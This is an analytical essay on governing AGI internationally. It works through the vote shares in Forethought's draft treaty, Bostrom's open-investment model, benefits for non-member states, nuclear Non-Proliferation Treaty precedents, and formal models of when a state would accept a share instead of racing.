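Members vote in proportion to their equity, and a simple majority settles most matters, so the United States, with its 52%, could decide these alone. Forethought chose this arrangement partly for speed and partly because it thinks Washington would reject anything less. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, which is meant to give the allies influence. These decisions include which company builds AGI, what constraints the AI's guiding principles must satisfy, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty.

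If every share carries a vote, the United States has 52% of the votes and the other eight founders have 15%. Their combined 67% is just above the 66.7% required for a major decision, so the United States would need either nearly all of its partners or some outside support to pass one. If the other founders' shares were proportional to the size of their economies, New Zealand would be the only partner it could do without.

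However, companies and individuals that buy shares get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and the project excluded their shares when counting votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote. It could then make every major decision by itself, including amendments to the treaty.

If companies and individuals own *c* points, the American share of the votes is 52/(100 − *c*), which reaches two-thirds when *c* is 22, almost everything on sale. It is also doubtful whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. Without those votes, the American share is 52/(90 − *c*), which reaches two-thirds when *c* is only 12, about half of what is on sale.

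| Which shares vote | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except the reserved 10% | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All except the 23% on sale | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | 100% |

The last two rows may also apply when the project starts. The 23% goes on sale in stages, and unsold shares presumably cannot vote. The United States would then have more than two-thirds of the votes while the project was choosing its contractor and deciding what principles to give the AI. Washington's experience with geostationary satellites suggests that losing later votes matters less to a country that controlled the early choices.

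Under the main text of Forethought's note, a major decision needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) as well as two-thirds of the votes. Four of the other eight founders could therefore block the United States however many votes it had. The treaty text in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission is probably an oversight in an unfinished draft, but it matters a great deal, because in several of the cases above no other voting rule would restrain the United States.

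Intelsat's negotiators avoided this problem by setting the threshold for decisions at the largest member's vote plus 12.5 points, so the United States needed partners however large its share became. The same rule would work for an AGI project and would also preserve the US veto.

Even a corrected version might not attract many countries. A reader of Forethought's draft called the plan "a permanent world dictatorship by Five Eyes" and doubted that China, or a Europe increasingly wary of the United States, would agree to it. The reader miscounted, because the 67% belongs to all nine founders and only five of them are in the Five Eyes, but the political objection still holds. The best answer is that without a treaty the United States might have all the votes, but this will persuade only countries that expect it to win the race to AGI.

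### Open Global Investment

The main alternative to a joint project is set out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for early work on the dangers of superintelligence. He proposes that private companies should build AGI, and that people and governments around the world should be able to buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom describes this as close to the present situation and offers it without great conviction.

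There could be several such companies or just one. In the single-company version, governments would help an "AGI Corp" get ahead, for example with subsidies, and would restrict its competitors' access to chips. Foreign governments, including America's rivals, could invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. Bostrom hopes a rival with a large stake would have less reason to race recklessly or attack the company. Investors would provide the money, so no government would have to find hundreds of billions of dollars.

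Buying stakes in existing AI companies is clearly faster to start than a new enterprise modelled on Intelsat. Investors can already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, and large institutions from friendly countries can often negotiate stakes in private AI companies. Intelsat took two years, which was quick for an international agreement but could be a long time if AGI is close.

The complete version would take longer. The United States reviews foreign investment in sensitive industries and can cap or block it, so letting Chinese funds buy a large part of AGI Corp would require a change of policy, and perhaps new laws. The companies might not want to go public either. They could easily afford the compliance costs, around $100 million a year for a very large firm, but they would have to disclose information that competitors could use. Most of what could be done immediately has therefore already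 been done, and it has not ended the race.

### Who would be in control?

Governments vote on what the project does under the draft treaty, whereas in Bostrom's model the shareholders and the company's board decide, and the host government can stop them. The company and the host government can therefore each refuse a dangerous step, while a nationalised project would have only one body with that power. Foreign governments could regulate AI products in their own countries and put diplomatic pressure on the host, but only the host could order the company to stop training a model.

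Foreign shareholders might have very little say. Bostrom suggests different classes of share, with one, ten or a thousand votes each, though these numbers are only illustrative. If founders and other key parties held 1% of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, that 1% would carry about 91% of the votes. A foreign fund that owned 20% of the company would then have less than 2% of the votes.

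Bostrom also compares the fairness of a private company with that of a nationalised project, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Share ownership around the world has a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A nationalised project owned equally by all Americans, and by nobody else, would have one of 0.96. By this measure, open investment is more equal than nationalisation.

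Bostrom gives no figure for an Intelsat-style project, but the same method gives a rough one. It relies on the generous assumption, also made in the nationalised case, that every country divides its stake equally among its citizens. The draft treaty would then score about 0.6 if the 23% on sale ended up spread evenly over the rest of the world, and about 0.85 if a few rich investors bought it all. It still does better than open investment on this measure, mainly because it reserves something for countries that cannot afford to buy.

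Some readers objected to the windfall for people who already own AI companies. One of them, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic for safety reasons, did not want to reward people for making a catastrophe more likely. Governments could tax very large gains more heavily, and Bostrom's model allows this as long as the rates stay well below 100%. But foreign investors would then have to trust the host government not to raise taxes too far. Most of the tax revenue would also go to the host by default. Bostrom concedes that this could lead other countries to prefer an Intelsat arrangement.

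It is unclear whether governments would be safer owners than companies. A different reader of Forethought's draft argued that one company might pull ahead, and that even several evenly matched companies might all have American chief executives who think alike. The leaders of nine countries would probably disagree more, which would make a joint project slower but harder for one person to take over.

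### What if the host seizes the project?

Both designs give foreigners a stake in something that would be largely on American soil, so both have to address the possibility that the US government will take it. Bostrom argues that American law protects shareholders better than it protects treaty partners. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and just compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign owners can sue in American courts. But if Congress passes a law that contradicts an earlier treaty, American courts follow the newer law, and the other countries have no remedy in those courts.

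The history of the atomic bomb supports this worry about agreements between governments. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would keep cooperating fully on atomic energy after the war until both decided to stop. Once the bomb worked, Congress cut Britain off with the McMahon Act of 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Treaties ratified by the Senate would have been somewhat stronger than these wartime agreements. But the agreements covered a strategic technology that close allies had developed together, so they are about the closest historical precedent for a joint AGI project.

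Property rights have failed too. Bostrom mentions the gold clauses that the American government cancelled during the Depression, the property lost by Japanese Americans it interned during the Second World War, and laws that allow it to freeze foreign assets in an emergency. AGI would give a president an unusually good excuse to declare an emergency. Bostrom therefore does not rely on courts alone. If influential people in many countries, including the United States, own shares, they will have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Multinational companies similarly bring in prominent local families as partners when they invest in countries with weak courts.

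A court can also award compensation for a loss without reversing it. In the 1870s the United States took the Black Hills of South Dakota from the Sioux, despite a treaty that guaranteed them the land. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back. Fair compensation would probably satisfy a pension fund with shares in AGI Corp, but a government that invested because it feared American domination would be in the same position as the Sioux, with a claim to money but no control over what it cared about.

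For a government like that, physical safeguards matter more than either kind of law. The draft treaty would divide the model weights, and both plans would spread data centres over several countries and could let foreign governments shut some of them down. The plans can also be combined, since AGI Corp could start under ordinary company law and governments could add a treaty later.

The draft treaty and AGI Corp differ more fundamentally in what they require of a rival. Under the treaty, a country has to stop frontier training to get its share. Anyone can buy ordinary shares in AGI Corp, so China could own 20% of it without slowing its own AGI work. Bostrom does not expect investment alone to make rivals give up their own projects at present, although it might make them hurry less. The closest the model comes to a bargain is a suggestion that only citizens of countries that accept a framework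 for responsible AI could buy the shares with extra votes. A country that refused would lose influence over the company but still collect dividends.

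## What non-members would receive

A benefit rewards a country for not building its own AGI only if the country could not get it otherwise, which rules out ordinary shares in Bostrom's AGI Corp. The builders will also want to withhold anything that helps a recipient build AGI. Few benefits meet both conditions, and the ones a serious rival would want most tend to be those that would help it build AGI.

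### Resources, access, money and assurances

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) groups the possible benefits by the stage of AI development they come from. A government can share the resources that go into a model (chips, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods), access to the finished model, or the money the model earns. The report, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is mostly about poorer countries. An offer to a rival would probably add security assurances and a say in decisions such as how to test a model or when to release it.

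| Benefit | Can the giver take it back? | Does it help the recipient build a rival system? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Not after delivery | Yes |
| Rented computing power | Yes, at once | Yes, unless the owner checks what customers run |
| Training methods and data | No | Yes |
| API access | Yes, at once | A little |
| Model weights | No | Yes, more than anything else |
| Money | Only future payments | Only if someone will sell it chips and expertise |
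| Promises of protection or restraint | Yes | No |
| Defensive technology | Usually not | Usually not |
| Votes and vetoes | Only by changing or breaking the rules | Not unless they come with technical secrets |

How much a resource helps depends on what the recipient already has. A shipment of chips does little for a country without the people to use them, and according to figures that Dennis and colleagues cite, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. China has the researchers and the methods but is short of advanced chips, so the same shipment could let it compete to build AGI again. Renting out computing power is safer than shipping chips because the owner can end the rental at any time, and cloud companies could classify their customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a dangerous model.

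API access is the easiest benefit to control, although customers can still use a model's answers to train another model. But access may not be worth much as a reward. In January 2025 OpenAI excluded only seven UN member states from ChatGPT, so almost everyone else would be promised that they can keep buying something already on sale to them. Access would be worth more to China, one of the seven, than to most countries. The poorest countries may not be able to use it. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection, and Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model cost about 17% of Ethiopia's monthly income per person, though prices have been falling quickly.

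Money is the most flexible benefit, because a government can spend it on things that have nothing to do with AI. Security assurances are easy to give but also easy to break. Defensive technology, such as software that finds security flaws or detects outbreaks of disease, is more durable, and sharing it can protect the giver too. The United States has set a precedent for sharing it with a rival by giving China data on objects in orbit so that their satellites do not collide.

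### Why a rival might want power instead

Giving non-members dividends or API access is benefit-sharing, whereas giving them model weights, vetoes or offensive military technology is power-sharing. The difference is one of degree, since a large enough income that nobody could cut off would also make a country more powerful.

If China stopped its frontier programme in return for dividends and API access, its researchers would find other work and its chips would become obsolete while the members' systems kept improving. After a few years, China would have little left to bargain with, and the members could cancel the dividends and the access. A Chinese leader who expected this would want something lasting before agreeing to stop. On this argument, a state with a serious AI programme would give it up only for a share of power.

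The argument is strong for a state that has a real chance of winning the race and fears domination if it loses. A state that expected to lose anyway might sensibly take the money. A state could also stop training but keep its laboratories, so it could restart if the members broke their promises. That would protect it only while restarting could still make a difference, which may not be long during an intelligence explosion.

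Sharing power also creates problems for the builders. A copy of the weights would give a rival most of what the ban was supposed to deny it. A shutdown switch is more promising, because it would let a country stop the project without helping that country build its own. Under Forethought's draft, the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could turn off the project's data centres, but non-members would not. Giving China a switch would do more for its security than any dividend. But China could also halt the project to extract concessions, so the United States would presumably refuse.

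If a joint project offered power to countries that gave up serious AGI programmes, but only dividends to the rest, it would also give any country that expected negotiations a reason to start a serious programme first.

### The good-standing package

Forethought's draft treaty offers non-members in good standing benefits but almost no power. They would receive their fraction of the profits and a fair share of "newly-valuable resources". They would also have the right to buy API access and could trade for new products that AI had developed. Members would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people within their own borders.

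Several of these terms are vague. The summary of the plan offers "cheap restricted API access", but the treaty text mentions only the ability to buy access and sets no price. It also doesn't define newly valuable resources, which might include minerals or solar energy in space that become worth exploiting once AI lowers the cost. The draft has no rule for dividing these resources, and a government could reasonably treat this promise as worthless until it does.

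The sovereignty promise is probably the most important part for a country that fears domination. Members would promise not to attack a country in good standing with AI, but they would not promise to defend it from anyone else or to refrain from attacking it with ordinary weapons.

Non-members would also lose the right to buy frontier chips, "e.g. H100s or better", which the draft lists as a benefit for members only. Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022, and many countries can buy it today. A non-member that had never planned to train a frontier model could therefore find it harder to run ordinary AI services on its own territory, and would have to rely more on the project's models.

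Countries not in good standing would be excluded from AI-related trade, a penalty that would become more severe as AI spread. If AGI did most economically useful work, nearly every new medicine, machine and piece of software would be an AI-related product, and exclusion would be close to a general embargo.

Members would decide which countries were in good standing by a two-thirds vote. The nine founders start with 67% of the equity, so together they could take away a country's status without any other votes. The draft doesn't explain what happens when a vote falls short. The United States, with its 52%, could block a two-thirds vote alone. It could therefore protect a friendly country if two-thirds is needed to remove good standing, or keep an enemy out if two-thirds is needed to grant it.

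### How large the share would be

Countries in good standing would split half of their 10% of the equity equally and the other half in proportion to population. Leaving out the nine founders, there are about 185 eligible countries with 7.4 billion people between them. If they all qualified, a country with *p* million people would own

5/185 + 5*p*/7400 percent of the project.

The equal half gives every country 0.027%. The population half adds another 0.027% for a country of 40 million, and more for larger ones. The payments below are based on the project distributing $1 trillion of profit in a year, a round number chosen to make the results easy to scale.

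| Country | Share | Yearly payment | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (1.45 billion people) | 1.01% | $10.1 billion | $7 |
| China (1.41 billion) | 0.98% | $9.8 billion | $7 |
| A country of 40 million | 0.054% | $541 million | $14 |
| A country of 5 million | 0.030% | $304 million | $61 |
| A country of 10,000 | 0.027% | $270 million | $27,000 |

The formula strongly favours small countries and does not depend on wealth. Liberia and Finland each have about 5.6 million people and would each receive about $308 million. That would be roughly 6% of Liberia's national income but about 0.1% of Finland's.

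An equal rule also does not account for what each country gives up. China has developers some months behind the frontier and India has nothing comparable, yet India would receive slightly more. The advantage of an equal rule is that no country can raise its payment by starting a programme. But China's $9.8 billion would be about 0.05% of its economy, which seems very little for abandoning a frontier programme. Whether such a share could change China's decision also depends on its chances in the race and what it expects to happen if it loses.

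Two details in the draft could make the payments smaller. Members receive everything that non-members in good standing receive, plus their own returns. Read literally, this gives the founders part of the 10% as well and reduces China's share to about 0.89%. The draft also does not list dividends as a major decision, so a simple majority would presumably settle them. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could choose to spend all the profit on the next training run and pay nothing that year.

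China could do better by joining. The draft invites it to buy some of the 23% of equity on sale, and as a member it would keep the benefits of good standing. If it bought 5% of the project, it would receive another $50 billion a year at the same level of profit, along with votes, a seat on the board and the right to buy frontier chips. It would have to pay about $56 billion towards a trillion-dollar training run, since the holders of the free 10% presumably contribute nothing. Even if China bought the whole 23% and every share carried a vote, the nine founders could together outvote it on major decisions.

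### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT, 1968) is the closest precedent for giving countries benefits in return for not building something. It recognised five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other parties agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. According to the preamble, the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology, including by-products of weapons research, should be available to all parties.

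Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) preserves the parties' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, according to the text on the UN disarmament office's page, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. A statement to an NPT conference, in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, stresses that the right covers only activities that comply with the treaty's ban on spreading and acquiring weapons.

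Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains something similar to API access. In the 1960s, some engineers hoped to dig canals and mines with nuclear explosions. The nuclear powers were to make any benefits of this available to the other parties at the lowest possible price, with no charge for research, but the other parties would never own the devices. Nobody used the provision because the technology was never practical. A promise of access to future products has little value if those products turn out not to be useful.

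Most of the practical help comes through the technical cooperation programme of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, which pays for work such as cancer treatment and pest control. The programme's fund had a target of €96 million for 2024. According to the IAEA, 111 of its 177 members paid their full share that year, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. The agency's head told its board that the programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024. Divided equally, €96 million would give each of them about €640,000. The dividend in the table above for a country of five million people is about 400 times as much.

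Recipients complain that the money is inadequate. In statements to the IAEA's board in June, G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, acknowledged that payments to the fund had reached 99.6% of the 2025 target, but said resources were still not "sufficient, assured and predictable" because the number of recipients had grown faster than the money. The bloc also objected to making nuclear security a condition of help. India's ambassador delivered one of the statements, though India has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Countries can belong to the IAEA without joining the treaty, so the agency's help is only loosely tied to giving up nuclear weapons.

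Such small sums cannot explain why about 185 countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Most of them had no realistic programme to give up, and each is safer if its neighbours also abstain. Bystanders might accept an AGI bargain for similar reasons, but they would have to give up more. The NPT allows a country to build its own reactors and even enrich uranium for peaceful use, whereas under the AGI bargain a country in good standing could not train a frontier model for any purpose without the project's permission.

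The NPT has been much less successful with the countries that wanted the bomb most. doc.surf's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* lists India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan as the countries outside it. North Korea, whose membership is disputed, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a weapon. India and Pakistan have also tested weapons, and Israel almost certainly has them. A nuclear treaty can survive these four exceptions because one more nuclear state doesn't cancel the others' deterrents, but a single state that kept working towards AGI could restart the race.

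Peaceful nuclear help may also have made some weapons programmes easier. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's projects since 1972 and found that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle were significantly more likely to seek weapons. The fuel cycle includes enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, both of which can produce material for bombs. This evidence is only suggestive, because some countries may have asked for that help when they already wanted a bomb. Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper developing countries' ability to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) is also sceptical of the link, and attributes the rarity of proliferation largely to governments that feared it and intervened to prevent it. For AGI, this favours giving non-members money and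 monitored access rather than chips or training methods.

### Strains on the nuclear bargain

The nuclear powers also promised to pursue disarmament, and other countries have long complained that they have not done so. After the treaty's review conference failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that non-proliferation and disarmament are "two sides of the same coin" (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Forethought's draft has no equivalent of disarmament. Its members would keep building more powerful systems, and non-members would have no date by which the inequality was due to end.

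A dispute over Iran was the immediate cause of the failure. The United States and Israel have attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, some of them under international safeguards. At the conference, the American delegate called Iran a "prolific Treaty violator" and accused it of enriching uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. Iran's delegate said two nuclear powers had attacked it on a false pretext. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), Iran objected when a later draft dropped a condemnation of the attacks.

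Iran is now considering leaving the treaty. Its politicians were debating this in mid-November (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Ten days later, *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* (Церковный, 2026) reported that withdrawal bills were registered in parliament, but did not say that any had passed. Iran's compliance is disputed, so this is not a clear case of members attacking a country that kept its side of the bargain. But other governments will notice that a country inside the treaty, with inspected facilities, was still open to attack. They may ask for more than a promise about sovereignty before they give up an AI programme.

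### Is a conditional offer coercive?

Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefits to force weaker ones into bad deals. They could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. They could also let a country come to depend on their models for its economy and public services, and later threaten to cut it off.

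Past benefit-sharing gives this worry some support. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that the word "sharing" may disguise dependence. They note that countries providing genetic material for medical research often do not receive the resulting products, including those for pandemics. Forethought concedes that its choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as possibly the only feasible option.

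The usual reply, that a country can turn down an offer, works for the dividend but not for the whole package. A country that refuses the dividend is no worse off than if nobody had offered it, but one that refuses Forethought's terms also loses its AI-related trade, much of which would have existed without the project. To that extent the package is a threat, which its defenders need to justify along with the benefits it offers.

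The members could argue that they may restrict frontier training in other countries, whether or not they pay compensation, because it endangers people beyond those countries' borders. Governments already restrict the sale of bomb-making materials on similar grounds. The argument is good if the joint project is much safer than the programmes it replaces, but poor if the members are taking the same risks themselves. It would hardly justify denying a country new medicines because an AI had helped to develop them.

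The members could make the package less coercive by letting countries that refuse it keep buying ordinary AI products. Those countries would then give up only the dividend and the promises, so more of them might refuse. This change would matter little for a bystander that could not train a frontier model anyway, but it would weaken the pressure on a rival to accept.

Recipients could also bargain for better terms before they sign. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could take the lead, since it is the largest market open to the big technology companies and OpenAI's second largest. India would give up very little AI development under the draft, but it could threaten to close its market to these companies. If it negotiated with other large non-members, they might get back the right to buy chips, or a say in who counts as in good standing.

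## When a state would take a share and not race

A government offered a share of the project's benefits has to compare that share with what it would get by racing. Besides the size of the share, it has to consider its chance of winning, the harm it would suffer if another country won, the risk of a disaster that hurts everyone, and the chance that the project's members keep their promises.

### A simple model of the choice

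The model below shows how these considerations trade off, using illustrative values relative to today's situation, which is worth 0. Winning the race is worth *V* = 100, living under the winner's domination is worth *D* = −50, and a disaster such as losing control of AI is worth −200.

A state that races wins with probability *p* and pays a cost *c*. The probability of a disaster is *q*. Racing is therefore worth

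(1 − *q*)(*pV* + (1 − *p*)*D*) − 200*q* − *c*.

A state that accepts gets a share *s* of the value of winning if the members keep their promises, which they do with probability *r*. If they break them, they dominate it. The probability of a disaster falls to *k*, because fewer developers are rushing. Accepting is worth

(1 − *k*)(*rsV* + (1 − *r*)*D*) − 200*k*.

Suppose *q* is 20%, *k* is 10%, *c* is 5, *r* is 80% and the share is 1%, roughly what Forethought's draft would give China. Accepting is then worth about −28. This is negative because the state would prefer that nobody built AGI under these conditions, but it can't choose that. A weak contender with a 20% chance of winning gets −61 from racing, so it accepts. A strong contender with a 50% chance gets −25, so it races.

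If the members raised the share to 5%, accepting would still be worth slightly less to the strong contender (−25.4) than racing. If they instead kept the share at 1% and raised the contender's confidence in their promises to 90%, accepting would be worth −23.7 and the contender would stop racing.

| Offer | Value of accepting | The state races if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% share, 80% confidence | −28.3 | 47% |
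| 5% share, 80% confidence | −25.4 | 50% |
| 1% share, 90% confidence | −23.7 | 51% |
| 5% share, 90% confidence | −20.5 | 54% |
| 1% share, 80% confidence, but no reduction in disaster risk | −47.4 | 31% |
| 1% share, no confidence at all | −65.0 | 17% |

Confidence matters so much because a kept promise is worth 51 points more than a broken one, with 1 point coming from the dividend and 50 from escaping domination. This assumes that a state is safe from domination as long as the members keep their promise. A government that would feel dominated even if it received its dividends on time would value the offer much less.

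Safety matters even more, because if stopping did not reduce the risk of disaster, the members would have to offer the strong contender about 36% of the prize instead of about 6%.

Fear of domination can make a state more inclined to accept a share or more inclined to race, depending on its confidence in the project's members. If *D* were −100, the strong contender would accept, because it would get −37 from accepting and −45 from racing. Its chance of being dominated is 18% if it accepts and 40% if it races. But if its confidence in the members fell below about 56%, accepting would carry the greater chance of domination, and more fear would make it more inclined to race.

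The stakes might also be lower than the model assumes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive advantage over the losers. If winning were worth only 30 and losing −10, even the strong contender would get −37 from racing and −22 from accepting a share.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats a state's chance of winning as fixed, but it depends on who else is racing. If most of the world's chips and researchers joined one project, an outsider's chance would fall. Governments may also overestimate their chances. At 80% confidence, a contender that believed it had a 60% chance of winning would want a share of about 22%. Two contenders could easily both believe this.

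The state in the model also decides only once, whereas a real state could restart its programme later, cheat on a small scale, slow down without stopping, or sabotage the project. Finally, a state is a collection of people who want different things. A technology company might lose its whole business under the bargain while the treasury collected the dividend.

### Enmity and the number of competitors

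*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a more formal model of how several teams competing to build the first powerful AI respond to each other. Each team can gain speed by giving up safety. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety. The team with the highest score wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of safety.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is "enmity". When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins. When it is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. If there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, the probability of disaster is

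1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if that is negative. Here *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five teams face 80%. Halving enmity reduces these figures to 0% and 60%.

The bargain could reduce both *n*, the number of teams, and *e*, the enmity between them. Merging national projects reduces *n*. A reliable benefit share reduces *e*, because the loser gets 1 − *e*, but a small share has little effect. Giving the loser 1% of the prize would lower the risk of disaster in a two-team race from 50% to 49.5%.

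Armstrong and colleagues also found a case in which more competitors make the race safer. When each team knows only its own capability, *e* is 0.5, and capability matters a great deal (*μ* = 5), going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams gamble under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When capability matters less (*μ* = 1), the same change raises the risk from 56% to 72%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore still recommend encouraging teams to merge.

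They also found that with two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. If a bargain collapsed after inspectors had revealed how close the competitors were, the race that resumed could therefore be more dangerous than the one the bargain had interrupted.

Competition may account for most of the speed of a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three companies developing AI from the point where it can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule. The probability of catastrophe is 75% if they race, an assumption taken from a scenario and not a forecast, and about 4% under the rule. Removing the contest for the prize closes over 90% of that difference. It closes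 less if each company is first made to take account of the harm its speed does to others, and the average over the two orders is 65%. If states behave like these companies, making second place nearly as good as first would remove much of the hurry, but a 1% share would leave the contest almost unchanged.

### Does a worse disaster make states more careful?

Economists disagree about when a state would take a share instead of racing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a possible AGI disaster makes no difference to who deploys first. A disaster would hurt both the country that deployed AGI and the country that waited, so the expected loss cancels out when a country compares the two options. Each country then deploys whenever it would rather be first than second, even if it expects deployment to do it more harm than good. Tan calls the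 range of cases where this happens the "suicide region".

Tan's remedy is to give the second-placed country a share of the prize. The share that removes the suicide region is

*S* = (1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*),

where *π* is the probability that the AGI is safe, *D* is now the cost of a disaster, and *I* is the cost of the investment. With a 20% chance of disaster, a disaster cost of 200 and an investment of 5, the share is 47%. That is close to an equal split, and nearly fifty times what Forethought's draft would give China.

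Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading AI gets further ahead of safety. When the risk is low, both companies race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last. When the risk is high enough, restraint can last but mutual racing can't. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress for a while. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

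The two models differ mainly in whether holding back makes anyone safer. Tan assumes the race is already under way and a rival will deploy if you don't. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can pause while safety research catches up, which reduces the danger to both sides. The accept-or-race model can represent either situation. If *k* equals *q*, the disaster terms cancel, as they do in Tan's model. If *k* is lower than *q*, they favour accepting.

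A state therefore needs to believe that stopping its own programme would make a disaster less likely. This is easier to believe for a country near the frontier, whose programme puts pressure on the leader, than for one that is years behind. But a state may also think its own engineers are more careful than the members'. In Tan's model, if a country thinks its AGI is ten percentage points less likely than a rival's to cause a disaster worth −200, its expected payoff from getting there first rises by 20 points. An American and a Chinese leader could each reason this way about the other.

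Some officials may give disaster very little weight. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that they might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival.

### How far behind the rival has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. States that are nearly level have more reason to race, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide the winner. If one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other races to overtake it. A mutual pause is easier to reach when the winner gains a smaller advantage, which supports sharing benefits. However, the bargain differs from a mutual pause because only one state stops while the other continues.

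*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, comes closer to the bargain. It describes two states, a leader and a laggard, that might discover a transformative form of AI. Their research also produces ordinary discoveries, which are useful but sometimes cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between them stays the same, and if either state cheats, the race resumes.

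The deal sometimes works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the two states cooperate only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, since it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader won't share, because it no longer fears the competition. When Stafford and Trager make losing a quarter as bad, the leader refuses to share at any gap. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier, by giving the leader more reason to avoid a race.

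They also examine a deal in which the leader pays the laggard to stop. The gap keeps growing until the laggard is so far behind that the leader can stop paying without starting a race. The laggard expects this, so it would start racing just before that point. The leader expects that in turn, and the deal unravels back to the beginning. This happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the transformative one is probably far away. Under other conditions, payments work and technology-sharing doesn't.

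Sharing gives a leader a continuing reason to honour the deal only if it transfers technical knowledge, which the project's members would want to withhold. Forethought's package is much closer to payment. API access also lets the gap between the project and outsiders grow, because a customer learns little about how to build the model.

Stafford and Trager use the negotiation of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban that gave other countries nothing in return. Other countries objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then added the articles on peaceful nuclear technology. At least one historian denies that the treaty was such a trade, but the timing suggests that the countries closest to a bomb had the most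 bargaining power.

### China's choice

China's chance of winning is hard to estimate. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and China had 231,000, about a fifth as much, according to Epoch AI data in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues. Yet China's best models are only months behind the best American ones.

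A state may prefer a share to a race if much of its progress comes from copying the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. The 81% comes from a calibration, not from measurements of China. The follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped completely. Such a country could stay close to the leader but would struggle to overtake it, which makes it a weaker contender than its AI models suggest. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch the stopped leader, so giving it chips as its share of the benefits would be risky.

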